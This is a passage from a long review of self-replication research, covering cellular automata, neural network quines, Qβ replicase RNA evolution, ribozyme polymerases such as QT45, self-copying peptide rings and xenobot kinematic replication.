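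A stronger kind of universality does guarantee self-replication. Some rules can simulate every other rule of the same dimension, using a fixed block of cells to represent each cell of the simulated grid. One of the rules they can simulate supports a self-replicating machine, so they must support one too. The Game of Life is universal in this stronger sense. The question is still open for Rule 110, a one-dimensional, two-state rule known to be universal in the weaker sense, though Cotler and colleagues conjecture that it supports self-replication.

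The existence of a self-replicating pattern also doesn't mean that one would form easily. A machine built by imitating another grid would be enormous, so a random starting state would be very unlikely to contain it. The Outlier's seed fits in nine cells, so sparse random grids can produce it.

### How much of the copying the rule does

A fair objection to these systems is that the rule does most of the copying. Cotler and colleagues make this criticism of an earlier one-dimensional replicator, whose designer built the copying mechanism into the rule.

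The objection is strongest for the rules that Lohn and Reggia found. A pattern of three cells, each with 13 possible states, can hold about 11 bits of information, while a rule table of 838 entries can hold about 3,100. The pattern has no room for a copying procedure, so the search must have put the procedure into the table. The 86 cells of Langton's loop can hold 258 bits, some of which are explicit instructions. Lohn and Reggia excluded patterns that simply split without changing shape, but this does not ensure that the pattern, rather than the table, carries out the copying. Within each search, they also ran every rule with the same pattern, so the score could not distinguish rules that copy only that pattern from rules that copy many.

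The objection applies differently to the Outlier because nobody selected its rule for copying, although the rule also contains more information than the seed (140 bits against nine). The pattern matters too, since 138 of the 140 small clusters die out under the same rule, whereas the modulo-two grid copies any pattern.

Neither system has much heredity. A three-component pattern has almost nothing to vary, and the Outlier's formations are nearly identical, whereas Chou and Reggia's loops can at least pass on a larger size. Unlike in the BFF soup, a better way of copying would generally have to come from a change to the rule, which all the patterns share and none can pass on.

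## Neural networks trained to copy themselves

Copying a neural network's weights is easier to score than copying a pattern on a grid, for which Lohn and Reggia had to devise a way to score partial success. When an untrained network predicts its own weights, each prediction is off by some amount, and gradient descent can gradually reduce those errors.

Chang and Lipson believed their *Neural Network Quine* (2018) was the first attempt to train a neural network to copy itself. A quine is a computer program that prints its own source code, and they treated a network's weights as its source code.

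### How a network can refer to its own weights

A network cannot output all its weights at once. If its last layer has 100 inputs and ten outputs, that layer alone has 1,000 weights, because each output has a separate weight for each input. Each extra output would add another 100 weights. The network also cannot look up its weights while it computes an output, and *Dalek* (2026) notes the same limit for language models.

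Chang and Lipson therefore asked for one weight at a time. They gave every weight an address. The network receives an address and outputs one number, its prediction of the weight stored there. The loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, is

loss = sum over all addresses of (predicted weight − actual weight)²

Each address is a long row of zeros with a single 1 in it. If the addresses were ordinary numbers, 5,001 and 5,002 would be almost the same input and would produce almost the same output, even though neighbouring weights can be very different. But the long rows bring back the original problem at the input end of the network, because the connections from the row to the first layer would outnumber the addresses. Chang and Lipson gave these connections fixed random values and left them out of the copy.

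Their network had 20,100 weights to predict. It also had about two million fixed connections, linking the 20,100 positions in the address to the 100 units in the first layer, so it copied only about 1% of the numbers it used.

### A network with two weights

Take a network with two weights, a and b. Its fixed connections turn address 1 into the number 2 and address 2 into the number 1, and the network multiplies that number by both weights. For address 1 it outputs 2ab, which should equal a. For address 2 it outputs ab, which should equal b. The loss is

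(2ab − a)² + (ab − b)²

The loss is zero when a = 1 and b = 0.5, because the network then outputs 1 and 0.5. It is also zero when both weights are zero, because the network then correctly outputs zero for every address. This second solution, which Chang and Lipson call the zero quine, is as trivial as an empty program that prints nothing.

Suppose training starts at a = 0.8 and b = 0.5. The outputs are 0.8 and 0.4, so the second is 0.1 too low and the loss is 0.01. The slope of the loss is −0.1 for a and 0.04 for b. Subtracting 0.1 times each slope gives a = 0.81 and b = 0.496, which lowers the loss to 0.0089. Further steps bring the weights towards 1 and 0.5.

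Chang and Lipson also tried a method they call regeneration, which replaces every weight with the network's prediction of it. In the small network, a becomes 2ab and b becomes ab. The table shows the results of repeating this from two starting points, one on either side of the working solution.

| Round | Starting at a = 0.8, b = 0.5 | Starting at a = 1.2, b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80, 0.40 | 1.20, 0.60 |
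| 2 | 0.64, 0.32 | 1.44, 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.41, 0.20 | 2.07, 1.04 |
| 4 | 0.17, 0.08 | 4.30, 2.15 |
| 5 | 0.03, 0.01 | 18.5, 9.2 |

One line of copies shrinks to the zero quine and the other grows without limit. Near the working solution, each round of copying roughly doubles the error, so even if a network copies itself almost perfectly, its later copies can be useless.

In the full-sized network, regeneration alone also led quickly to the zero quine. But it worked well when Chang and Lipson alternated it with training:

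| Network | Loss | Typical error per weight |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90.16 | 0.067 |
| After 100 passes of training | 32.10 | 0.040 |
| After ten regenerations, with one pass of training for each | 0.86 | 0.0065 |

Smaller weights also produce smaller errors, so a low loss could mean only that the weights were shrinking towards zero. Chang and Lipson report that the weights behind the best result were about as large as those of an ordinary network, so this is unlikely. They also tried hill-climbing, an evolutionary algorithm with a population of one, which changes the weights at random and keeps any improvement. It needed about 5,000 passes to do as well as plain gradient descent had done in ten.

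### Copying and classifying digits

Chang and Lipson then trained a slightly larger network both to copy itself and to recognise handwritten digits. They added the classification loss, scaled by 0.01, to the copying loss. After 30 passes, the network classified 90.41% of the test digits correctly, compared with 96.33% for an identical network trained only on digits.

Training favoured classification over copying. The combined loss fell at first and then rose, because the copying error grew while classification kept improving. If training continued, the classification loss settled and the copying error grew out of control. Chang and Lipson compare this to animals that stop reproducing when starving.

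A more mundane explanation may be that Chang and Lipson, to save computation, held the targets fixed during each pass and updated them afterwards, whereas the slopes in the two-weight example account for a and b being targets as well as weights. A step that improves the predictions of the old weights also changes the weights, so the true loss can go up. Even when copying was the only task, the loss rose under two of the six variants of gradient descent they tried, so competition from the digits cannot be the whole explanation.

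Other experiments suggest that a second task need not damage copying. Gabor, Illium and colleagues (2021), in *Goals for self-replicating neural networks*, gave copying and the second task separate inputs and outputs, and found that the second task could even stabilise copying. Illium, Zorn and colleagues (2022), in *Constructing Organism Networks from Collaborative Self-Replicators*, built a large network with a tiny network in place of each weight. They trained every tiny network to copy itself and the large network to do a shared task. When the task was adding two numbers, all the tiny networks learned to copy themselves. When it was recognising digits, only about a quarter did, and most of these were connected to the empty edges of the images, where the task demanded little of them. Removing that quarter barely changed the large network's accuracy, which was a little over 80%.

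### Fixed points and fertile copies

The tiny networks copied themselves by a different method, which Gabor's group had introduced in 2019. The network receives a weight's current value and position, and outputs a new value for that weight. Applying a network to itself means doing this for all its own weights. If every new value is within a small tolerance of the original, the network is a fixed point, and the group counts it as a self-replicator.

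Illium and colleagues report that repeatedly applying an untrained network to itself sends its weights to zero or infinity, as in the two-weight example. Networks trained instead to return their own weights usually reach a nonzero fixed point, with errors of no more than one in ten million.

That accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because the network receives as input the weight value it has to output. A network that simply output that value unchanged would copy itself perfectly and would copy any other network just as well, much like the identity function in Fontana's gas. Chang and Lipson's network has a harder task, because it has to store information about its weights in those same weights.

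A fixed point reproduces itself exactly, which leaves no room for heredity. Randazzo, Versari and Mordvintsev looked for networks whose copies vary but remain fertile, meaning they can make working copies themselves. As Illium and colleagues describe the method, the training target is the copy made by a slightly altered neighbour instead of the network's own weights. Networks with similar weights then learn to have similar offspring, which should keep small errors from growing in each generation as they do in the two-weight example. The variation was limited, since one lineage could produce flowers in countless colours but nothing other than flowers.

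### A description or a copy

Schmidgall (2021), in *Self-Replicating Neural Programs*, doubts that neural quines truly replicate themselves, because they depend on outside machinery that they do not produce. To copy Chang and Lipson's network, a separate program has to collect its predictions for all 20,100 addresses, build an empty network with the same shape and fixed connections, and fill in the weights. Regeneration doesn't produce a second network, because the predictions replace the parent's own weights.

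A copier in the BFF soup also depends on outside machinery, the interpreter. But it writes its code into memory that the interpreter will later run, so its copies make more copies without further help. A neural quine's predictions have no effect until an outside program installs them. That program could also ignore the predictions and copy the weights directly from memory, where it already reads them to calculate the loss.

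Chang and Lipson argue that their design has the components von Neumann required: the addresses are the description, the network is the copier, and the fixed connections embed one in the other. The comparison is strained, because the addresses contain no information about the weights and no part of the network builds anything. The network does contribute a description of itself, since the same installing program would fill in the wrong weights if it queried an untrained network. But the objection that the copying happens elsewhere is correct.

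### Networks that write the program that builds them

Schmidgall tried to bring more of the machinery inside the copier. He wrote a program that builds and trains a small network, and the network's task is to write out the program:

1. The program reads its own text into memory.
2. It trains the network to produce that text one character at a time. The network receives only its own previous output and some random noise.
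3. When the network gets every character right, the program saves the network's text as a new file and runs it.
4. The new program starts again with an untrained network.

Here the offspring inherits the training procedure but none of the weights. The program still doesn't need the network to copy itself, because it has its own text in memory from the start and could save that directly. Schmidgall acknowledges that computers can copy memory trivially, and defends using a network partly as a way to study evolution.

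For that purpose, he had each program produce two offspring, with random changes to the network's size and to its learning rate, which sets how large each training step is. At most 16 programs could run at once, and any new one beyond that limit replaced the oldest. The first programs took 175 seconds on average to make a copy. By the time 500 programs had run, the average was 41 seconds, and the learning rate had risen from 0.001 to about 0.015. No score rewarded speed, but faster programs left more offspring, much as shorter ones did in Tierra.

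Shvartzman and Ram (2024), in *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, used networks' own copying errors as the source of variation. Each network has a genotype of 100 bits. A separate network, trained beforehand and then left unchanged, translates the bits into Python code that specifies the new network's layers. The new network starts with random weights and learns to classify handwritten digits and to reproduce any 100-bit genotype it receives. It then copies its own genotype, and any mistakes are mutations in its offspring. Networks that classify better have more offspring.

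This is closer to von Neumann's scheme than a neural quine is. The trained network works like his copier, B, and the translating network and the Python interpreter act as the constructor, A. But the constructor is part of the substrate and is never copied.

The genotype also sets the relative weight of copying and classifying in training, so the mutation rate can evolve. Shvartzman and Ram ran 1,000 of these networks for 6,000 generations and saw the mutation rate evolve. They also saw clonal interference, in which lineages with different useful mutations compete and slow one another's spread.

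### Training a grid to copy a pattern

A neural network can also serve as the update rule of a cellular automaton. Sinapayen's *Self-Replication, Spontaneous Mutations, and Exponential Genetic Drift in Neural Cellular Automata* uses grids in which each cell's state is a list of 16 numbers, four of which set its colour and opacity. The same small network updates every cell based on its own state and those of its eight neighbours. Gradient descent adjusts the network's weights until a given starting pattern turns into a target picture, usually after 96 updates of the grid.

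Sinapayen first trained the network to turn one picture of a bacterium into two. The copies failed to replicate because they differed slightly from the original, which was the only pattern the network had learned to double. She solved this by replacing half the starting patterns in each round of training with the network's own earlier output. In a second experiment, a small black "egg" grew into a striped fish, which moved left and laid another egg.

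The patterns soon crowded the grid, so Sinapayen moved each new egg to an empty grid by hand and followed the line for 100 generations. She always kept the first egg, so there was no selection, but the fish still changed. In one line, a forked stripe appeared at generation 82 and passed to later generations. Differences between eggs closely matched differences between the fish that grew from them.

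The loss rewarded copying but not heritable change, so the copying came from a targeted search and the heredity was a by-product. *Biomaker CA* (2023) attributes the variation to noise in the cells' states. But Sinapayen also found heritable changes when all the cells updated together, with no deliberate randomness, so noise can't be the full explanation if the rule is truly deterministic. She suggests rounding errors, randomness in the hardware or chaotic behaviour as possible causes.

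*From Text to Life* (2024) distinguishes systems that copy themselves from systems that copy patterns they produce. Sinapayen's grids copy only patterns, since the weights belong to the substrate and are not copied. In *Self-Replicating Neural Cellular Automata* (2026), each agent passes on its 44 parameters, with mutations. But cloning is a built-in operation, so the system is useful for studying the diversity that follows from copying rather than how copying arises.

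### Copying under a different loss

Chang and Lipson; Schmidgall; Shvartzman and Ram; and Sinapayen all included copying in the loss. Their results show that gradient descent can find a way to copy when copying is the target, but they don't show it producing a copier when the loss measures something unrelated.

Zorn, Illium and colleagues (2023), in *Social Neural Network Soups with Surprise Minimization*, came closest. They put ten networks of 26 weights each into a soup where one network can "attack" another. The attacker processes the other network's weights one by one and replaces them with the results. Unlike a BFF copier, it doesn't write itself over its partner. An attacker that passes every value through unchanged has no effect on the other network, so accurate copying gives a network no way to spread.

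Zorn and colleagues trained each network to predict what an attack would do to its weights, and sometimes to estimate how accurately another network copied itself. They did not train any network on its own copying errors. They also added a "catalyst", a network that never changed and occasionally attacked the others. The networks' predictions improved, and their errors in copying themselves also fell, which the researchers call a beneficial side-effect.

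This is weak evidence that self-replication can emerge as a by-product of training for something else. For a network, predicting its own weights after an attack that barely changes them is almost the same task as copying them, and the other task refers directly to copying. Training was also not enough without the catalyst, whose attacks drew all the networks' weights into the same region. If the weights in that region were smaller, the total copying error would have fallen even without the networks getting better at copying.

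## Molecules that copy by templating, and their evolution in the test tube

Unlike the networks in that last soup, RNA can spread by accurate copying, because every new strand can serve as the pattern for more strands. RNA is a chain of units called nucleotides, each of which carries one of four bases, A, C, G or U. A pairs with U, and C pairs with G, so a strand can act as a template:

1. Loose nucleotides line up along the strand, each opposite the base it pairs with.
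2. A catalyst joins them into a second strand, the complement.
3. The two strands separate.
4. Each strand then acts as a template. The complement of GCAUC is CGUAG, and the complement of CGUAG is GCAUC again.

Chemists call one strand the plus strand and its complement the minus strand. Recovering the original sequence takes two rounds of copying, as it does for BFF copiers that write themselves backwards. Because pairing works for any sequence, a changed base passes into the copies too, so templating provides heredity. The feedstock is the loose nucleotides, and the substrate is the chemistry of pairing plus any added enzyme.

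The third step often fails. Attwater, Augustin and colleagues (2025), in *Trinucleotide substrates under pH–freeze–thaw cycles enable open-ended exponential RNA replication*, describe double strands of more than about 25 nucleotides as dead ends. They had to heat one 30-nucleotide double strand above 90 °C to separate it. At that temperature, the magnesium that RNA enzymes need also breaks RNA apart. Separated strands rejoin within seconds or minutes, while an RNA enzyme takes hours or days to copy one.

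Copying errors are the other obstacle, because the error threshold limits how long a sequence can be and still persist. If each nucleotide is copied correctly 90% of the time, fewer than one copy in 100 of a 45-nucleotide strand is perfect. Many of the errors come from G pairing with U, which it binds more weakly than C.

### Spiegelman's experiment

Qβ replicase, an enzyme from the bacterial virus Qβ, avoids the problem of strand separation by releasing each new RNA as a single strand. The RNA can therefore keep doubling at a constant temperature. *The Contribution of Ribosomal Protein S1 to the Structure and Function* (2017) calls the mechanism of this release an unsolved mystery.

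In *An Extracellular Darwinian Experiment with a Self-Duplicating Nucleic Acid Molecule* (1967), Mills, Peterson and Spiegelman put the virus's RNA in a test tube with purified replicase and nucleotides. There the RNA only had to multiply, whereas inside a cell it also has to encode the virus's coat and part of the replicase.

The first reaction ran for 20 minutes at 35 °C. The researchers then moved 0.02 ml of it into a fresh 0.25 ml mixture, and continued this way for 74 transfers. Each transfer diluted the RNA about 12-fold, so strands that multiplied slowly soon disappeared. They also shortened the reactions in stages, down to five minutes for the last 22, which favoured the strands that took the least time to copy.

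After the fourth transfer, the tubes no longer produced RNA that could make a virus. By the 74th, the RNA had lost 83% of its length and was producing new molecules 15 times as fast. The shorter length explains a factor of about six, since the same quantity of RNA now made six times as many molecules. The remaining factor of 2.6 came from faster synthesis, which suggested to Mills and colleagues that the shorter RNA also interacted more efficiently with the enzyme.

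Selection had produced a short sequence that the replicase could still copy, which is difficult because random fragments of the viral RNA cannot complete the process. But selection could not improve the replicase itself, since every tube received it from the same preparation. The experiment was therefore a targeted search that made copying faster, starting from a molecule that the replicase already copied.

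Mills and colleagues called the RNA self-duplicating because the RNA, not the replicase, determines which sequence the replicase makes. *Towards open-ended evolution in self-replicating molecular systems* (2017) objects that the replicase replicates the RNA. The objection is fair, but the replicase does not copy most other RNAs, so the template contributes at least the features that the replicase recognises.

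According to *Constructive Approaches for Understanding the Origin of Self-Replication and Evolution* (2016), Spiegelman's group repeated the transfers with a little ethidium bromide, a dye that hinders replication. After 25 transfers, the RNA had three mutations and resisted the dye better than the original RNA.

*Emergence and diversification of a host-parasite RNA ecosystem through Darwinian evolution* (2020) describes a more recent version in which a "host" RNA encodes the main subunit of Qβ replicase, the enzyme that copies it. The researchers supply purified bacterial machinery that translates the gene into protein. Parasitic RNAs without an intact copy of the gene soon appear and use the host's replicase, as Tierra's parasites used their neighbours' copying code. The reactions take place in droplets about two thousandths of a millimetre across, and a parasite in a droplet without a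 host cannot multiply because it has no replicase.

### RNA that appeared without a template

Qβ replicase can also produce self-replicating RNA when nobody has added any RNA to the tube. The obvious explanation is contamination, because a single stray strand could multiply until it was easy to detect. Sumper and Luce (1975), in *Evidence for De Novo Production of Self-Replicating and Environmentally Adapted RNA Structures*, tried to rule out contamination.

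They first worked out how many stray strands contamination would require. The reaction normally took place in 200 microlitres, but it still worked in 0.02 microlitres, one ten-thousandth of the volume. If contamination were the cause, even the tiny sample must have contained at least one stray strand, so the full volume must have contained at least 10,000.

Next, they lowered the concentration of nucleotides. The replicase still copied added RNA at about 80% of its maximum rate, but without added RNA it produced nothing in 15 hours. Adding about five strands started synthesis, so 10,000 stray strands should have started it too if they had been present.

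In another test, they left out one of the four nucleotides for two hours and then added it. The RNA that grew had a completely different sequence from the usual product. But when they put five to ten strands of the usual RNA in the tube at the start, that RNA took over, so the usual RNA could not have been present in the runs that produced a different one. Tubes with inhibitors, including ethidium bromide, also yielded new RNAs after delays of several hours. Some of these RNAs grew best with the inhibitor present, and others grew only with it.

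Under the best conditions, however, separate tubes produced RNAs with very similar chemical fingerprints, which is surprising if each sequence arose independently. Sumper and Luce suggested that the enzyme favours certain short sequences when it assembles RNA, and that the RNAs that copy fastest then outcompete the rest. They also admitted that the enzyme might have been contaminated with a short piece of RNA, too small to be a template for the final product.

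The dispute continued into the 1980s. In 1983, critics reported that replicase purified by their own method produced no RNA without a template. Three years later, defenders of the original claim prepared the enzyme by the critics' method and again obtained RNA without a template. They also found that the replicase joins loose nucleotides into short, more or less random strands, which are a plausible source of the first templates.

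*In vitro characterisation of the MS2 RNA polymerase complex reveals host factors* (2022) reports that purified Qβ replicase still produced multiplying RNA after a delay of five to ten minutes, while the replicase of a related virus, MS2, produced none in 75 minutes. This comparison does not show whether the RNA came from contamination, because the MS2 enzyme might be unable to copy the same stray strands. The 1975 controls are better evidence, and they favour the view that the RNA was newly made rather than copied from complete contaminating templates.

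If that reading is correct, this is spontaneous emergence, but from a far more favourable starting point than a random soup of programs, because the tube already contains an enzyme that evolved to copy RNA.

### Two RNA enzymes that build each other

Some RNA molecules, called ribozymes, act as enzymes, so an RNA might be able to copy itself. Chemists find new ribozymes by running an evolutionary algorithm in a test tube. They make a huge pool of random RNAs, recover the few that perform a chosen reaction, multiply them with protein enzymes, and repeat the cycle. *RNA Synthesis by in Vitro Selected Ribozymes for Recreating an RNA World* (2015) describes one such search through about 10^15 sequences, each with 220 random nucleotides. The search produced the class I ligase, which joins RNA strands about ten million times as fast as they join without help.

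Lincoln and Joyce (2009), in *Self-sustained Replication of an RNA Enzyme*, redesigned another strand-joining ribozyme as a pair, E and E′. Each member joins two pieces to make the other:

E + A′ + B′ → E + E′

E′ + A + B → E′ + E

The pieces base-pair with the enzyme, which joins them with a single bond. Each enzyme is about 70 nucleotides long, according to Chemistry World's *An evolving, self-replicating RNA system adds weight to 'RNA World' theory*. The pair doubles in about an hour at a constant temperature without any protein, and Joyce, in *Evolution in an RNA World*, reports that this can continue indefinitely. The chemists have to keep supplying the four pieces, so the process is closer to assembling prepared parts than to copying a sequence one nucleotide at a time.

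This also restricts what the enzymes can inherit. In a competition between 12 pairs, the tube contained 48 kinds of piece, all designed by people. Enzymes occasionally joined pieces from different pairs, and some of the new combinations replicated faster and came to dominate. But 12 versions of A and 12 of B allow only 144 versions of E, which is about 7 bits of information, compared with 140 bits for a free choice of 70 nucleotides.

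### RNA enzymes that copy other RNA

An RNA polymerase ribozyme can inherit much more, because it builds a strand from single nucleotides or very short pieces, but the copying is also much harder. *How Strong Is the Case for the RNA World?* (2026) notes that by 2013 one such ribozyme could make a strand of more than 200 nucleotides, longer than itself, but only on favourable templates, which did not include its own sequence.

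Joyce's group has evolved its polymerases from the class I ligase over dozens of rounds of selection. *Witnessing the structural evolution of an RNA enzyme* (2021) describes a 182-nucleotide version and the evolution of its successor, 52-2. In *RNA-catalyzed evolution of catalytic RNA*, Papastavrou, Horning and Joyce (2024) then kept only polymerases that could build a working copy of the ancestral ligase. A few copying mistakes stop the ligase from working, so the selection favoured accurate polymerases. The main polymerase to emerge, 71-89, differs from 52-2 by ten mutations.

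Papastavrou and colleagues tested whether the extra accuracy mattered by having both polymerases copy the hammerhead, a small ribozyme that cuts RNA. In each of eight rounds, the polymerase made the minus strand and then a new plus strand, and the researchers kept the hammerheads that could still cut. With 52-2, over half of the hammerheads had at least five mutations by the third round, and almost no activity was left by the eighth. With 71-89, the hammerheads still averaged fewer than five mutations in the eighth round and still worked, though they had lost some cutting activity as they became easier to copy.

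The error threshold explains why a modest difference in accuracy had such a large effect. Over a full cycle from plus strand to plus strand, 52-2 copies 81.4% of nucleotides correctly and 71-89 copies 89.1%. The hammerhead has 12 nucleotides that cannot change, and all 12 survive a cycle in about 8% of copies made by 52-2 and 25% of those made by 71-89. At 71-89's accuracy, only about one in a billion copies of a 180-nucleotide polymerase would be perfect, although many of those nucleotides could probably change without harm.

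Between rounds, the researchers purified the RNA and used protein enzymes to convert it to DNA, multiply the DNA and turn it back into RNA. A control with only the protein steps showed no significant preference for particular sequences, so the selection came from the ribozymes. Still, 71-89 evolved another RNA and did not copy itself.

### Separating strands with acid and ice

Philipp Holliger's group builds RNA from triplets, pieces of three nucleotides, instead of single nucleotides. An earlier triplet polymerase, described in *Ribozyme-catalysed RNA synthesis using triplet building blocks* (2018), could make its catalytic part only as five separate segments, and two of the plus-strand segments needed some triplets that the researchers had joined beforehand.

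Triplets turned out to help with strand separation as well. They settle along separated strands and stop them from rejoining, and the ribozyme then links them into new strands. Attwater and colleagues used this in a repeating cycle:

1. Add acid and heat the tube to 80 °C for two minutes, which separates the strands.
2. Neutralise the acid and freeze the tube in liquid nitrogen.
3. Keep it at −7 °C for about a day. The growing ice leaves salt and RNA behind in a little unfrozen liquid, concentrated more than 200-fold, where the ribozyme does its copying.

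Copies of a 29-nucleotide piece of the ribozyme increased by a factor of up to 1.26 per cycle, and at that rate they double about every three cycles. The whole ribozyme, which is several times longer, did not replicate.

In another experiment, the team started with templates that had 17 random nucleotides between fixed ends. Over 40 cycles, much shorter products displaced the full-length ones, as in Spiegelman's experiments. The shortest of the main types also multiplied fastest, 1.37-fold per cycle.

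RNA appeared here too when the team added no template. They traced much of it to the ribozyme, which is itself RNA and so can act as a template. Between 25% and 75% of the products partly matched the ribozyme's complement. Another 5–20% resembled neither the ribozyme nor its complement, and the team thinks the ribozyme generated these sequences from scratch.

### A polymerase of 45 nucleotides

Large ribozymes are hard to copy and unlikely to arise by chance, so Holliger's group searched for a small one, using random pools instead of descendants of the ligase. In *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026) tethered each random RNA to a building block and gave it a chemically tagged primer, a short strand from which copying begins. An RNA that joined the primer to its own building block acquired the tag, which let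 the researchers isolate it. Later rounds required the RNAs to add more triplets and used different templates, to favour polymerases that could copy many sequences.

After 18 rounds, one ribozyme of 51 nucleotides dominated. The researchers trimmed it to 45 and called it QT45. It can build its minus strand from a mixture of all 64 triplets, and its plus strand using a minus-strand template. The team ran the two reactions separately, and each took 72 days.

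QT45 must be folded to work as an enzyme and unfolded to serve as a template. When it makes its minus strand, some molecules are folded while others are open, so both jobs can go on in one tube. Making the plus strand is harder, because finished QT45 molecules stick to the minus-strand templates and block them. Gianni and colleagues tried adding a six-nucleotide piece at different positions, and some of these pieces relieved the blockage. The successful plus-strand reaction used one such piece and only the triplets that the sequence required, which left little room for variation.

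The table compares QT45 with the other ribozymes.

| Ribozyme | Nucleotides | What it copied | Rate or yield | Accuracy per nucleotide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E and E′ | about 70 each | each other, from prepared pieces | doubled in about an hour | one join per copy |
| 71-89 | roughly 180 | the hammerhead | 7% minus and 11% plus strand in 24 hours | 89.1% over both strands |
| Triplet polymerase | over 250 | a 29-nucleotide piece of itself | up to 1.26-fold per cycle | – |
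| QT45 | 45 | its minus and plus strands, separately | 0.24% and 0.17% in 72 days | 94.1% for the minus strand |

Only E and E′ sustain their own numbers, and they can inherit very little. QT45 comes closest to general self-copying, but it breaks down much faster than it copies. Its half-life under standard conditions is about 117 days, so roughly a third of the molecules would be lost in the time needed to get these tiny yields. In the team's model, working variants would make up less than 0.5% of a population at QT45's present accuracy. They would make up about 12% at an accuracy of 97.4%, which an earlier triplet polymerase achieved on another sequence.

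The search for QT45 selected for the copying of RNA in general, with self-copying as the eventual aim, so it was close to a targeted search. Gianni and colleagues estimate that about one random sequence in 10^16, or 53 bits, would fold into a QT-type ribozyme. Their pool held about 1.2 × 10^13 sequences, so the chance that it contained such a ribozyme was about one in 900. Yet they found this ribozyme and two unrelated polymerases. Either they were very lucky or, as they suggest, many other short RNAs can also copy RNA.

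### Rings that copy themselves when stirred

The chemist Sijbren Otto's group works with self-copying molecules that contain no nucleic acid. Each building block is a small molecule with two sulphur groups and a short peptide (a chain of amino acids). Oxygen makes the sulphur groups bond to each other, which joins the building blocks into rings of various sizes. These rings keep breaking open and exchanging building blocks.

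*Exponential self-replication enabled through a fibre elongation/breakage mechanism* (2015) describes a solution in which rings of three and four units dominate at first. If the solution is agitated, rings of six units appear, stack into fibres and eventually use up most of the material. If it is left still, it contains almost no six-unit rings. Adding ready-made six-unit rings speeds up the formation of more, which confirms that they promote their own production.

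The first fibre forms by chance. Fibres grow only at their ends, so stirring speeds growth by breaking them and creating more ends. Suppose a fibre of 100 rings gains 100 rings an hour. After ten hours, it has 1,100 rings. If stirring instead breaks each fibre in half whenever it reaches 200 rings, the number of fibres doubles every hour, and after ten hours there are 1,024 fibres containing 102,400 rings in total. *Automated device for continuous stirring while sampling in liquid chromatography systems* likewise reports that the growth rate is proportional to the number of fibre ends.

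Stirring can also determine which molecule predominates. *Light-Mediated Interconversion between a Foldamer and a Self-Replicator* (2024) describes a building block that quickly forms rings of 15. If the solution is stirred, self-copying rings of six replace them over several days, but if it is left still, the larger rings last at least a month. The building block also affects which ring copies itself. In *Stochastic Emergence of Two Distinct Self-Replicators from a Dynamic Combinatorial Library* (2022), changing one of its five amino acids changed the self-copying ring from eight members to three.

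The chemists supplied the building blocks, the oxidation and the stirring, and these replicators emerged spontaneously through competition between rings. The fibres are only slightly different from the salt crystal, because with one kind of building block, ring size is almost the only feature a fibre can pass on.

Even so, selection can act on ring size. *Selectively advantageous instability in biotic and pre-biotic systems* (2024) describes an experiment in which Otto's group continually added one chemical that forms rings and another that breaks them down. A larger ring outcompeted a smaller one, although it copied itself more slowly, because it was less likely to break down. For example, if the smaller ring makes six copies and loses four in the time the larger ring makes four and loses one, the smaller ring gains two copies and the larger ring gains three.

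## Frog-cell clusters that build new clusters by moving

In Otto's experiments, someone had to stir the solution before the fibres would multiply, but small balls of frog cells move by themselves. In a dish of loose cells, their swimming pushes some of the cells together into new balls, which may then swim as well. Roboticists call this kinematic replication, meaning a parent makes copies by moving and assembling parts from its surroundings, without growing or dividing. Von Neumann's machine in its reservoir of parts would have worked the same way. Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues (2021), in *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms*, report the first known case in clusters of cells.

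Roboticists Sam Kriegman and Josh Bongard and biologists Douglas Blackiston and Michael Levin made the cell clusters that the press calls xenobots, after *Xenopus laevis*, the African clawed frog that supplies the cells. The first xenobots, in 2020, had shapes chosen by an evolutionary algorithm and used pulsing heart muscle to move. Later ones swam with cilia, tiny beating hairs on the surface of the skin. According to BBC Science Focus' *An AI created robots out of living tissue*, Blackiston scattered dye particles across a dish to see whether the swimmers could push anything. They pushed the dye and also tiny glass beads, so the team tried loose frog cells next.

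### From embryo to offspring

A day-old frog embryo has a patch of tissue called the animal cap, which later forms skin and nerves. To make a parent, Blackiston removed a cap with forceps and left it in a mild salt solution. The tissue healed within about an hour, rounded into a ball of some 3,000 cells and grew cilia over its surface. After four days it could swim. The balls are about half a millimetre across and do not feed. They live on yolk from the egg for 10 to 14 days, then shed cells and fall apart.

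The loose cells came from the same part of other embryos. The researchers soaked the caps of 30 embryos in a solution without calcium or magnesium, which loosens the cells' hold on one another. They discarded the outer layer, which stays intact, and drew the rest in and out of a pipette until the cells separated. A round of copying then went as follows:

1. They spread about 60,000 loose cells over the bottom of a dish 60 mm wide.
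2. They placed 12 adult clusters in the middle.
3. They left the dish still, in the dark, for 20 hours.
4. They took out the parents and kept the new piles of cells for five or six days, to see which would swim.
5. They moved the 12 largest offspring to a fresh dish with new loose cells.

As the parents swim, they push loose cells into one another. The cells stick on contact, and each pile contracts into a ball. A pile of at least about 50 cells can grow cilia and swim, so the smallest swimmers have about a sixtieth of a parent's cells and about a quarter of its width.

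Without parents, no offspring formed at any density of loose cells that the team tried, so the cells do not gather into large enough piles by themselves or through currents in the dish. The researchers had kept the lights off because heat from the lamps caused weak currents.

In four of five trials, the parents produced one generation of offspring, and then the copying stopped. The fifth trial, which had the highest density of loose cells, reached two generations. Offspring became fewer and smaller with each generation until they were too small to swim.

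In an interview with Grow by Ginkgo (2022), Levin suggested that the clusters may be running out of yolk, and that feeding them might let them build piles indefinitely. A lack of energy could limit how much each cluster does, but it explains the decline between generations less well, because each generation is made of fresh embryonic cells with their own yolk. A more direct explanation is that smaller swimmers build smaller piles. Bongard said in the same interview that supplying more loose cells helped a bit, with diminishing returns.

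### The search for a better shape

Each round of copying takes a week in the laboratory, so Kriegman and colleagues ran an evolutionary algorithm in a physics simulator to test many parent shapes quickly. The simulator builds clusters out of small elastic cubes called voxels and treats each loose cell as a single sticky voxel. Random forces on a cluster's surface represent the cilia.

The algorithm started with 16 random shapes. To test one, it put nine clusters of that shape among 1,262 loose cells and ran the dish for three seconds of simulated time. It then deleted the parents and every pile of 108 voxels or fewer. Any larger piles had half a second to round up before they received cilia and became the next parents, in a dish topped up with loose cells. The cycle continued until no pile exceeded 108 voxels. The score was

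f = s/p + g

Here g is the number of generations of offspring, s is the size of the largest pile in the last round, and p is the threshold of 108 voxels. Suppose the first parents build a pile of 130 voxels, which becomes an offspring, and the largest pile that this offspring builds has 54 voxels. One generation succeeded and the next reached half the threshold, so f = 54/108 + 1 = 1.5.

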